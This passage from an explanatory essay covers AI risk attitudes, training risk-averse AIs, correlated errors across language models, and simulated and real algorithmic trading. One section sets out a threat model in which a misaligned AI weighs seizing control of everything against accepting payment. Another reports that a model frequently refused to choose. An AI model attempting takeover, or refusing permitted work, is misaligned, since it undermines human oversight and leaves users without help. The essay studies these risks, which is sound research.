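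Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models increasingly just calculate the average. Older models came closer to neutrality when they could reason first or see all the options together, which makes the calculation easier. This may also explain why GPT-4o was nearly neutral when Hartley and colleagues asked it directly for a number. If the suspicion is right, models from competing developers could make the same choices because they use the same rule. When asked to choose for themselves, five of the nine current models in the study valued the gamble at exactly 9.5 tokens.

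Claude Opus 5 was the main exception. It was more cautious when choosing for a person than for itself, and it was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. In one of them, it chose a sure allowance of 14 decisions in every hundred without human review over an even chance of 80 or 10. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol preferred the gamble even when the sure allowance was 34. The paper's figures show that Opus 5's answers also varied more with the wording than the other models' answers did, although the text describes Opus 5 as more stable.

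Models that were neutral or nearly neutral towards risk in small bets became more risk-averse in large ones. As the gamble's average value rose from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from neutral to accepting about 8 percent less than the average, while Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash went from accepting about 5 percent less to about 15 percent less. A company that tested an agent with a small budget could therefore misjudge how it would handle a large one.

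Stating the consequences of a bad result made caution more reliable. Rewording the prompt hardly affected the cautious choices when a scenario said that a low result would close a bridge or get a bank seized, but small changes in wording had much larger effects when a low result only meant less revenue. A factory might therefore get steadier behaviour from its purchasing agent by telling it that the plant will close if parts run out.

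All of these gambles had even odds. Reserves matter most when a disaster has a chance of 1 percent or less, and Mikaelson and colleagues say such cases need further study.

*Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on six models that played poker, first against copies of themselves and then against one another. Against copies, GPT-5.4 entered about 45 percent of hands, while the three most cautious models entered about 18 to 23 percent. When the models played one another, GPT-5.4 won 30.8 percent of all hands and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most cautious model, won 8.1 percent.

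Bolder models won more hands, partly because cautious opponents folded. But a player can win many small pots and lose everything in a few large ones, and the published results include the average win but not the average loss. Most models became more cautious when the researchers gave them fewer chips than their opponents. Gemini adjusted least of the six despite its cautious record, which shows that such a record does not prove that a model responds to danger.

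### Training AI systems to be cautious about resources

Developers could also make caution a goal of training. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems so that each additional dollar or unit of computing power is worth less to them than the last. They want this as a safeguard in case a system has goals its developers did not intend.

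Suppose such a system thinks it has a 50 percent chance of seizing control of everything. If it values resources in proportion to their quantity, people would have to offer it more than half of everything to make cooperation the better choice. Thornley and MacAskill would instead train it to act as if the value of w dollars were

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This value rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1, so the attempt to seize everything is worth at most 0.5. If the system assigns a 51 percent chance to people honouring a promised payment of x dollars, cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)). That exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if the system discounts future payments by 10 percent a year.

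The degree of caution doesn't need to be exact. With a coefficient 10,000 times smaller than 0.01, the payment would be about $3.94 million, which could still be affordable for a very capable system. But a system that is too cautious might prefer to steal a small sum with near certainty.

Developers can safely train only on small gambles, but the caution this teaches has to hold when the prize is enormous. Researchers tested this in 2026 by training the open model Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then offering it hypothetical prizes far larger than the world economy. It chose the cooperative option in about 2 percent of these cases before training and about 70 percent after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate worked answers. Two other training methods reached 52 and 39 percent. Caution therefore carried over to some extent, but even the best of these models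 took the dangerous gamble about a third of the time.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), Dhoot, Pandey, Thornley and colleagues trained four models on a description of a risk-averse character instead of sample gambles. On questions in unfamiliar formats, the two Qwen models chose as intended in 90 and 95 percent of cases, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained on gambles. On the two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better. One of the Gemma models became too cautious and turned down every favourable gamble in a test of close calls. All four models also developed a stronger preference for immediate rewards, which is worrying because such agents may need to give up some reward now for protection later.

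Thornley and MacAskill concede that the scheme would not restrain a system that is more confident of seizing power than of being paid. They expect it to work on earlier, weaker systems, which could help make later ones safe. Another objection is that paying AI systems teaches them to want resources or gives them the means to rebel. Thornley and MacAskill answer that almost any goal makes resources useful, so systems will probably want them anyway, and that small payments would add little to their power. Outsiders could also try to bribe a system that works for small sums, though it might trust its developer's promises more than an outsider's.

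Copying an agent creates another difficulty. If each copy cares only about its own pay, the developer has to pay every copy. If the copies care about their combined resources and face separate gambles, their wins and losses largely average out, as they did for the large families of gamblers. For this reason, Dhoot and colleagues note, an agent that treats its own choice as evidence of what similar copies will choose may become closer to risk-neutral again.

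### Would competition preserve this caution?

A system that is cautious about its own resources may not hedge in its work. If the factory pays its purchasing agent a bonus for low costs, even a very risk-averse agent may choose the single supplier, because a rare fire hardly affects its pay.

Thornley and MacAskill treat this separation as an advantage. Hedge funds pay risk-averse traders in ways that encourage them to take more risk with the fund's money, and AI companies could do the same with their systems. If so, customers would lose little by choosing cautious systems, and competition would put little pressure on companies to abandon them. In Dhoot and colleagues' tests, general knowledge and reasoning scores also stayed close to those of the original models.

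The separation is incomplete, however, because caution about the model's own money carried over, though more weakly, to users' money. Mikaelson and colleagues imagine a hedge fund manager who wants a risk-neutral model and tries one with a small sum. If the model then managed the full portfolio more cautiously, the manager would miss millions in gains and switch to another model. Mikaelson and colleagues report that Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, very often refused to choose, which could also drive away other customers.

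So far, caution has not kept a model from ranking among the best. Opus 5 was the most risk-averse of the frontier models profiled, and it also led the simulated vending-machine test in July 2026. Its developer can keep the next version risk-averse if enough customers value that or do not mind it.

Agents that reinvest their own money would face much stronger selection against caution. With the value function above and the even-money bet that wins three times in four, the best stake s satisfies e^(0.02s) = 3, which gives about $55 however rich the agent is. An agent that started with $1,000 would have about $2,400 on average after 50 rounds. A Kelly gambler growing at its long-run rate of 14 percent a round would have about $690,000. Thornley and MacAskill count slow growth as a safety benefit, because it keeps a misaligned system from gradually buying its way to power. But if people let many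 kinds of agent keep and reinvest their earnings, the cautious ones would soon hold a negligible share of the money.

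## Measurement: how often different AI systems fail together

The effect of selection depends heavily on whether losses hit agents one at a time or all at once, and the examples so far have assumed one or the other. Researchers measure where real systems lie between these extremes by giving many systems the same cases and comparing their mistakes.

### Counting joint failures

Suppose three systems read the same 10,000 invoices and each gets 10 percent of them wrong. If their errors are independent, all three should fail together on about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent of the invoices, or 10 of them. If all three fail on 300, the observed rate is 30 times the expected one. The highest possible ratio here is 100, which occurs when all three fail on exactly the same 1,000 invoices.

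Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed this ratio as a general measure:

share of cases that every system gets wrong / product of the systems' error rates.

Independent errors would produce a value of 1, and a higher value means the errors are correlated. Inaccurate systems will often all fail by chance, and dividing by the product of the error rates accounts for this.

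A high ratio can arise even when the systems have no part in common. Suppose 2,000 of the invoices are smudged, and each system misreads half of the smudged ones at random and none of the others. Each still errs 10 percent of the time, but all three fail on about 250 invoices, which gives a ratio of 25. The remedy depends on why the systems fail together. A fourth system with the same error rate would read about half of those 250 invoices correctly, but it might read none of them correctly if all the systems had learned the same mistake from the same data.

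### Shared algorithms and shared parts

Shared systems can do harm even without a shock. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The paper proves that both firms may choose the algorithm even though both would do better if neither used it.

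An example with invented figures shows how two firms can hire worse by sharing an algorithm, even one more accurate than their own evaluators. Suppose only one of many applicants suits the job, and each firm is equally likely to choose first. Each firm's own evaluator ranks her first half the time, independently of the other's. The algorithm ranks her first 60 percent of the time and second 12 percent. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two choices, so one of them hires her 72 percent of the time. If they use separate evaluators, the second firm has a 50 percent chance of choosing her whenever the first misses her, so one of them hires her 75 percent of the time. But neither firm gains by going back to its own evaluator alone, because if its rival uses the algorithm, a firm has a 36 percent chance of hiring her with the algorithm and 35 percent without it.

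Competition removes useful variety in this case, but it would preserve some if the algorithm were only slightly better than the evaluators. If the algorithm ranked her first 55 percent of the time, a firm whose rival used it would have a 33.5 percent chance of hiring her with the algorithm and about a 36 percent chance with its own evaluator. One firm would therefore use the algorithm and the other its own evaluator.

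Most AI products are not identical, so Bommasani and colleagues asked whether systems that share only some components also fail on the same people. They first trained groups of models on German credit records and American census data. The models in some groups learned from the same people's records, while those in other groups learned from separate samples of the same data. Models that shared records generally failed the same people more often, but their individual error rates were nearly identical to the other models', so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference. The gap in shared failures closed as the samples grew.

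Experiments on whether sharing a base model makes systems fail together gave mixed results. On a set of celebrity photographs, models trained from scratch failed together more often than models built on the base model CLIP, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suspect that CLIP's much larger training data kept the models built on it from learning quirks of the photographs. On text, models failed together most when developers left the base model unchanged and trained only a final layer. A method that left 99.92 percent of the parameters unchanged led to about as many shared failures as one that adjusted them all, so the number of shared parameters is a poor guide to how often models fail together.

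These models were small and the tasks were simple, but the results partly answer whether a base model resembles the Texas cytoplasm. Models built on the same base can share a weakness, and how developers adapt the base affects how much of that weakness remains. Adding only a prompt to a base model changes none of its parameters, so products built this way most resemble the arrangement with the greatest overlap on text.

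### Commercial systems in use

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to systems sold by companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. It used an audit that tested three competing systems on each of eleven datasets between 2020 and 2022. The table shows five of the datasets. The last three columns are calculated from the published error rates.

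| Dataset and task | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, observed | All three wrong, if independent | Ratio | Share of the best system's errors that both others also made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent, spoken commands | 1.9%, 2.5%, 8.1% | 1.0% | 0.004% | about 260 | 53% |
| Digit, spoken commands | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 12.9% | 2.7% | 4.9 | 59% |
| AFNet, emotions in faces | 27.7%, 31.7%, 35.9% | 17.8% | 3.2% | 5.6 | 64% |
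| Waimai, sentiment of texts | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 6.5% | 0.3% | 22 | 59% |
| IMDB, sentiment of texts | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 4.3% | 1.4% | 3.0 | 32% |

The ratio is highest for the most accurate systems because their errors would almost never coincide if they were independent. The last column, which is more useful to a buyer, shows that in nine of the eleven datasets both competitors also failed on 42 to 67 percent of the cases the best system got wrong. A customer who used the best system and kept the other two as backups would have had no correct answer in those cases.

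Toups and colleagues then looked at what happened when one of the three systems improved. Both competitors were also wrong in 27 percent of the cases it could have corrected, but in only 10 percent of the cases it did correct. In one year, Amazon's system corrected 303 mistakes on the Waimai texts, and at least one competitor had already got each of those texts right.

A developer judged by average accuracy gains as much from correcting a mistake that only its own system makes as from correcting one that every competitor's system also makes. The shared mistakes may be harder to correct, although Toups and colleagues had no difficulty labelling the examples they inspected. Unless developers get an extra reward for solving cases that no other system can, competition on average scores will tend to leave the shared mistakes in place.

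Human experts also fail together. Toups and colleagues compared AI systems with dermatologists on images of skin disease. Within each group, members were all correct or all wrong about an image more often than they would be if their errors were independent, and this effect was stronger among the dermatologists. Replacing several human experts with several different AI systems may therefore not increase shared failure, though replacing them with copies of one system is more likely to.

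### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Two systems can also fail on the same case in different ways. If one purchasing agent orders too many parts and another too few, their errors partly cancel out across the industry, but if both order too few, the shortages add up. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

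The study used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, which rank models by test results. On Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models gave the same answer an average of 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. Random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. The other leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options. There, models gave the same answer 42 percent of the time when both were wrong, compared with 12.7 percent for random wrong answers. These figures do not measure how often both models err.

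Larger groups of models also fail together. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports that 37 models all missed the same 160 questions in a test of more than 12,000. If they had picked wrong answers at random, about 23 percent of the models would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share varied widely between questions, and on some, all 37 chose the same wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant, to find which models agree most. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, coming from the same company raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture (the design of the network) raised it by another 7.6. On HELM, a shared company added only 2.2 points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average also agreed more often than two average models, by about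 5 points on Hugging Face and 13.5 on HELM.

More accurate models may give the same wrong answer more often partly because the questions they still get wrong are harder and have one especially plausible wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for this. Mistakes in the answer key would also inflate measured shared error, because two good models could both give the right answer and be marked wrong. Even so, accuracy and shared error appear to be correlated, so buyers who always choose the most accurate model may also be choosing models that fail alike.

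Using models from different companies does not guarantee variety either. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, which were about 22 percent of all the questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

Shared errors can also distort selection when developers use one model to grade others. In these tests, the judge model overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it made the same mistakes itself. The bias was often largest for models from the judge's own company. A developer who chose candidates using such a judge would favour those that share its mistakes, so the mistakes would spread even without anyone copying files.

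### A second vendor as a hedge

Suppose a factory uses AI systems from two vendors to make the same purchasing decisions. Each system gets 10 percent of the decisions wrong, and the other system also gets half of those wrong. When both err, they give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, as models do on HELM. The factory acts only when the two agree and has an employee check the rest.

The factory will then act on a mistake in 3 percent of decisions (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6), compared with 10 percent if it used one vendor without checks. The employee has to check 12 percent of decisions. If the errors were independent and each decision had three equally likely wrong answers, the factory would act on a mistake in only 0.33 percent of decisions. Adding the second vendor therefore helps, but about nine times as many mistakes get through as a buyer who assumed independence would expect.

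Taking a majority vote among models may not correct the errors they share. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. If errors were independent, a majority vote of 15 models that were each right 75 percent of the time would be right about 98 percent of the time.

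On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, so the group contained useful variety. But a buyer cannot use that variety without some way to tell which model is right, such as checking the text of the law.

A second vendor still protects the factory if the first has an outage or withdraws its model, provided the two don't share a data centre or base model. How well it protects against bad decisions depends on how often both vendors' systems make the same errors. In the earlier example with two parts suppliers, splitting the order paid for itself if the chance of a stoppage was above 2 percent a year. If half of all stoppages closed both suppliers, the chance would have to be above 4 percent. Shared failures make a backup less valuable to each buyer, so more buyers will drop it. They also make the remaining losses harder to insure, because the claims arrive together.

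### Traders that act alike

In a market, each trade moves the price that everyone else sees, whereas one model's wrong answer on a leaderboard does not affect the next model's question. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) studies how similarly language models trade and how this affects prices.

They gave seven models the same 64 trading situations, which differed in the gap between the asset's price and its true value, recent price movements, volatility and analysts' views. For each model, they estimated how its trades responded to the gap and subtracted that response. They then compared what remained for all 21 pairs of models. If the remainders have variance σ² (a measure of spread) and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average across N traders is

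(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first part shrinks as more traders join, but the second does not. Ross and colleagues found a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010 for the average of any number of models, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The average of a hundred such models would have a variance of about 0.010, compared with 0.0002 if the models were independent.

The remainders were more alike in pairs of more capable models. In a regression, a pair's average score on a general knowledge test and whether its two models shared a provider together accounted for 58 percent of the variation in similarity between pairs. Sharing a provider had no significant effect. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more companies would not address the main cause of the similarity.

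That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not 21 separate observations. The paper lists two models from each of four companies, but one of the eight is missing from these pairs, so only three pairs share a company. Kim and colleagues compared far more pairs and found that the company did matter. The remainders also include sensible reactions to analysts' views and price movements, so two good models could have similar remainders because both used that information well.

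Ross and colleagues then let language models trade in a simulated market with one asset. Its true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Each market contained copies of one model and noise traders, who bought and sold at random. As the copies' share of the market increased, the price stayed closer to the true value. When the copies made up the whole market, the price was off by an average of 1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it traded most aggressively against mispricing, although it was the least capable of the three in general tests.

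Similar behaviour therefore lowered risk when the agents had accurate information, but raised it when every agent received eight comments claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With these comments, the average pricing error in a market of only language models was five to seven times as large as in a market of only noise traders. Mixed, neutral comments had no such effect.

When agents read the false comments, Gemini's trades moved the price towards the true value 68 percent of the time, Haiku's 54 percent and Sonnet's 42 percent. Sonnet, the most capable model, did worst, but the comments also told agents to trade on the lower value, and Sonnet may have followed that instruction most closely. Because every agent in a market ran on the same model and read the same comments, the experiment cannot separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of sharing false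 news. A mixture of models might have done no better if all of them believed the comments.

In another experiment, greater capability also did not make the market more efficient. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that the smallest of three models produced the most efficient double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both make offers.

### A run on a fund

Investors can also harm one another when all of them have accurate information, if each fears that the others will leave first. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, compared two kinds of AI investor in a simulated fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom could withdraw early. An investor who withdraws receives 1, but the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay it. If W investors withdraw, each one who stays receives

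2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the fund's investments are doing. At θ = 0.7, staying pays 1.40 if nobody else withdraws but only 0.92 if the other 29 do. Below 0.5, withdrawing is always better, and above about 0.77, staying is always better. In between, it is reasonable to stay if the others stay and to leave if they leave.

The first kind of investor used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Over 500,000 rounds, each program kept an estimate of what each action was worth and adjusted it a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. The programs learned to act together, withdrawing when θ was below about 0.56 and staying invested when it was above that.

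The researchers then made θ the probability that the fund would pay its full return. If it defaulted, those who stayed got nothing. The average payoff was the same as before, but the programs now withdrew together even when θ was well above 0.77. Each default cut a program's estimate of the value of staying by a tenth. Once the estimate fell below 1, the program usually withdrew, so it rarely received the payoffs from staying that would have corrected the estimate.

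In a draft from June 2025, Anand and colleagues also tested a single program with no other investors whose withdrawals could hurt it. It too withdrew more readily when default was possible. Much of the collective run therefore came from many programs making the same learning error.

The losses here occurred because every program chose a certain payment over a risky one under the same conditions. That choice looks like a hedged heuristic, so cautious agents can also cause a shared failure.

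The second kind of investor was DeepSeek's R1 language model. Thirty copies received identical prompts, with the model's randomness setting at zero. Default risk hardly affected them, because they calculated the average payoff. But when θ was between 0.5 and 0.77, tiny numerical differences between runs led identical copies to different conclusions. Some expected the others to stay and stayed too, while others planned for the worst case and withdrew.

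Copies of a model therefore do not always act alike, but the disagreement did not make the fund safe. At θ = 0.55, staying is worthwhile only if at most 13 others withdraw. The disagreement may also be specific to this model and prompt, since the earlier draft found that reasoning could help OpenAI's models settle on a common threshold.

### Ways to restore variety

Giving agents different information can make them act differently even if they reason the same way. When Anand and colleagues gave each copy of R1 its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ, all 30 adopted the same kind of rule, withdrawing if their reading was below a threshold. At θ = 0.55, 16 withdrew and 14 stayed because their readings differed. Separate readings also stopped the Q-learning programs from all acting alike near the threshold, although more of them withdrew than theory predicts.

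Kim and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wu and others in which neither rewording prompts nor adding randomness to answers restored the variety that a model's output lacked. Either method would have been cheaper than using several models.

Using different models helps more. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers used the same model, 75 percent of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used different models, about 20 percent got none. If each employer chose at random, 0.3 percent would get none, though some applicants may be unsuitable for the job and rightly get no interview.

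Less variety among models can sometimes give better results. In another simulation, employers hired the best applicants when each used a recent model from a different company. These models made more similar errors than a random selection of models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. When all employers used one model, applicants who found jobs were also more likely to get ones they preferred, because the same people received most of the offers and could choose among them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites a theoretical result that such uniformity makes outcomes much less predictable for high-risk applicants.

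Competition can sometimes preserve variety. Kim and colleagues describe a model by Raghavan in which firms benefit from being accurate and from differing from their rivals, so a firm may do better with a less accurate AI model that its rivals do not use. This is a form of density dependence, but it preserves variety only if being different benefits firms in ordinary business, not just during rare shocks.

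Ross and colleagues suggest that developers could train models to behave differently or vary the information they receive, but leave open whether this would make the models less capable. Buyers can already look for variety, because leaderboards test many models on the same questions. Suppose a buyer's main model errs on 10 percent of cases. One backup also errs on 10 percent and shares half of the main model's errors, so both fail on 5 percent of cases. Another backup errs on 15 percent but shares only a fifth of the main model's errors, so it and the main model both fail on 2 percent. The second is the better backup if the buyer can tell when the main model is wrong, but a ranking by accuracy would put the first one ahead.

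Such comparisons mostly cover ordinary questions, so two models that make different mistakes on them could still fail together in a situation no test includes. But a large overlap in their mistakes would be a warning, as yellow leaf blight was before the corn epidemic of 1970.

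## Observation: high-frequency trading as an ecology of competing programs

Programs have competed for real money in financial markets for decades, so their history offers a check on the theory and the short experiments. Trading firms have copied each other's successful programs and dropped those that lost money. Several times, many programs failed within the same hour or week.

High-frequency trading programs react within thousandths or millionths of a second, and their profits depend on reacting before other programs do.

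### What the programs do

On a modern exchange, an electronic order book lists the prices at which traders are offering to buy or sell a share. A new order trades with the best offer in the book. If several offers have the same price, the oldest trades first.

A market maker offers to buy a share at one price, say £10.00, and sell it at a slightly higher one, say £10.01. It earns the difference, called the spread, whenever it completes both trades. Other traders accept this cost because they can buy or sell immediately.

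Other programs look for stale prices. If a share jumps to £10.05 on one exchange, a market maker may still be offering to sell it at £10.01 on another. A program that takes the offer before the market maker cancels it gains about 4 pence a share at the market maker's expense. Traders call this latency arbitrage, because latency is the delay between a signal and a response.

Execution programs carry out large orders for investors such as pension funds, splitting each order into small pieces so that it moves the price less. Many set their pace by trading volume and rely on other traders to find the right price. Other programs follow the flow of orders. If the order book holds many more offers to buy than to sell, the price is more likely to rise, so a program can profit by buying early.

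*An ecological perspective on the future of computer trading* (Farmer and Skouras, 2011) compares trading programs to species in an ecosystem. Each program does one narrow task, so the market contains many specialised kinds, and the earnings of one kind depend on how much money the others trade with. Farmer and Skouras have first-hand experience of the business because they founded an automated market-making firm together.

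They describe the relationship between two strategies, A and B, by the change in A's average return when more money follows B:

g(A,B) = ∂r(A)/∂x(B),

where r(A) is A's average return and x(B) is the amount of money in B. If each strategy lowers the other's return, they are competitors. If each raises it, they are symbiotic. If more money in B raises A's return while more money in A lowers B's, A preys on B.

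Pairs trading is an example of predation. Many mutual funds keep a fixed proportion of their money in each company, so they rebalance by selling shares that have risen and buying shares that have fallen. Pairs traders look for two similar shares whose prices have moved apart, then buy the one that fell and bet against the one that rose before the mutual funds trade. They make more profit when the funds rebalance more, and the funds' returns fall as pairs trading increases. But when two prices have moved apart by accident, pairs traders help bring them back to their proper values.

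Some strategies depend on others to correct the imbalances they worsen. Suppose a program buys because the order book holds more buyers than sellers. Its purchase removes an offer to sell, which worsens the imbalance and widens the gap between buying and selling prices. The wider gap attracts market makers, who restore the balance, but if they are absent, the imbalance remains.

Programs also adapt to small details of an exchange's rules. The London Stock Exchange used to end its closing auction at a random moment in the 30 seconds after 16:35:00. In data that Farmer and Skouras examined, the expected closing prices of more than 50 of the 424 most-traded shares changed at 16:34:59, the last second in which an order was certain to count.

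### The race for speed

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame the race for speed on the design of the exchanges. An exchange accepts orders at any instant and processes them one at a time. Several firms may see public news at the same moment, but the exchange still has to process one firm's order first.

Suppose ten equally fast firms react to such news, and one of them has a stale offer in the order book that is worth £2 to whoever takes it. That firm tries to cancel the offer while the other nine try to take it. It loses £2 nine times in ten, so it charges all its customers a wider spread to cover the loss. Each of the ten firms can gain by becoming slightly faster than the rest. If they all become faster, the prize is still £2, but they have all paid for new equipment.

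Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then match them all at a single price. Being a millionth of a second faster would then rarely matter, and firms would have to compete on price.

Public data record only successful orders, so for years nobody could count the races. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) uses every message that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. A race appears in these records as several attempts on the same share at the same price and nearly the same time, some of which fail.

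The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest British companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. Races made up about 22 percent of all trading in these shares. The winner typically beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 percent of races, the first loser's message had reached the exchange slightly earlier, but random delays in the exchange's computers put the winner ahead.

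An average race was worth about £2, and the winner lost money in one in five. Six firms won 82 percent of the races and made 87 percent of the losing attempts. They took far more stale offers than they supplied, so much of the money came from firms outside the group.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth about £60 million a year in Britain. Extrapolating from one exchange, they put the figure for the world's stock markets at $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 to $8.4 billion. Ending the races would reduce what investors pay to trade immediately by 17 percent. The races cost an investor who buys £100,000 of shares about £5, which most households would not notice, but the total is enough to pay for a great deal of fast equipment. Budish, a co-author, also helped propose the reform that would end the races.

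### Who stays in business

High-frequency trading firms tend to take in more revenue when they are faster than their rivals. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) studies 16 firms that traded 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014. The fastest firm took in about 51,000 Swedish kronor a day in these shares, while firms outside the top five took in about 11,000. Once the researchers accounted for a firm's speed rank, its absolute reaction time had no clear effect on revenue.

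The fastest firms earned more by reaching more of the profitable trades before anyone else, not by earning more per krona traded. When the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections, firms that moved up the speed ranking gained more revenue than firms that moved down. Only seven firms changed rank, so Baron and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

Over the five years, the fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 millionths of a second to about 10. The average firm's revenue hardly changed, as one would expect if firms were racing for a prize of fixed size. The London School of Economics' *What have we learnt about financial ecology, market speed & auctions?* (2023), a retrospective on the work of Farmer and Skouras, similarly concludes that being faster than rivals is worth even more to a firm than people think, but that further gains in absolute speed no longer improve markets.

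Luck is a less likely explanation for these results than for those of a 17-day contest between language models, because firms that did well in one month usually did well in the next over a five-year period. New firms earned less, tended to be slower and were more likely to leave the market. A few firms earned most of the revenue throughout.

However, competition did not remove the slower firms. Only about half of the 16 firms reacted at speeds close to the fastest, and the average reaction time across all 16 stayed at about 25 milliseconds. Many of the slower firms presumably made money in other ways, such as by analysing more information before each trade.

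### Fast firms with small positions

The winners look like lean maximizers in their speed but cautious in how much they own. Most of the 16 firms held few shares during the day and almost none at the close. Firms whose largest holdings were small relative to their trading earned more. A ratio one standard deviation lower went with about 21,000 kronor more in revenue a day, nearly twice the daily revenue of a slow firm.

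Baron and colleagues also cite the share prospectus of Virtu, a firm in their sample, which reported one losing day in 1,238 days of trading. Virtu published this figure to attract investors, but it fits the pattern in the Swedish data. A firm that holds small positions at any moment loses little when prices move, and a fast firm can cancel its offers before others take them.

Competition therefore favoured a hedge here because the hedge's benefit is visible. A market maker with large holdings loses money every day that prices move against it, and its owners can compare its results with a more careful rival's within weeks. A factory's second supplier, by contrast, may show no benefit for thirty years.

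Keeping holdings small protects the firm but not the market. A firm that limits its holdings cannot buy for long when everyone else is selling, so it has to sell what it has just bought or stop making offers. If one firm does this, others take its place, but in a large shock they all have the same reason to do it. The cautious AI investors in the simulated fund caused a similar shared failure when each chose the safe payment.

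Farmer and Skouras think it unlikely that any firm has a business reason to build a program that stays ready to buy in a crash, even though such a program could in principle make money. The program would cost money to maintain every year, and nobody could test how well it worked or reward its designers until a crash came.

### August 2007: similar funds sell together

Statistical arbitrage is pairs trading on a large scale, with programs that compare a thousand or more shares. Farmer and Skouras show how competition weakened one such strategy, used by the trading firm Prediction Company. In 1975, the correlation between its predictions and later price movements would have been about 15 percent. By 1998, it was about 5 percent, though the strategy still made good money. They estimate that the number of funds with similar programs grew from a handful in 1990 to thousands in 2007.

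These funds borrowed heavily because removing most of the risk from their bets had also removed most of the return. About half of the variation in an average share's return comes from the whole market and another quarter from its industry. Pairs traders cancel out both and bet on the remaining quarter. They have to enlarge these bets with borrowed money to match the stock market's returns.

The Kelly rule gives the best amount of borrowing. If a strategy earns an average of μ a year before borrowing, with a standard deviation of σ, long-run growth is highest when leverage equals μ/σ². The rule assumes well-behaved returns and leverage that a fund can adjust at no cost. At a leverage of L, growth is approximately

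Lμ − L²σ²/2.

The table applies this to invented figures, with σ at 10 percent and no interest on the loans:

| Average return before borrowing | Leverage | Average return with borrowing | Long-run growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4 | 16% | 8% |
| 2% | 4 | 8% | 0% |
| 2% | 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 2% | 8 | 16% | −16% |

When competition halves the return from 4 to 2 percent, a fund should cut its leverage from 4 to 2. But investors are used to an average return of 16 percent and can move their money elsewhere. According to Farmer and Skouras, managers usually respond by borrowing more, because they share in the gains and their own losses are limited. A manager who wants to keep showing 16 percent has to raise leverage to 8, and the fund then shrinks in the long run. Borrowing therefore rises with crowding, and each makes the other more dangerous.

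In the summer of 2007, losses on American home loans left many financial institutions short of cash. They sold what they could sell quickly, including the holdings of statistical arbitrage funds. Closing these positions lowered the price of shares that other such funds owned and raised the price of shares they had bet against. Those funds lost money and cut their own positions, which caused further losses at other funds.

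In *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, Khandani and Lo (2011) did not have the funds' own records, so they reconstructed the timing of the selling by simulating typical strategies on actual share prices. The results point to a short burst on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening of the market until 1 p.m. From 8 August, market makers also withdrew some of their money. A simulated market-making strategy lost heavily that week, though it was profitable before and after.

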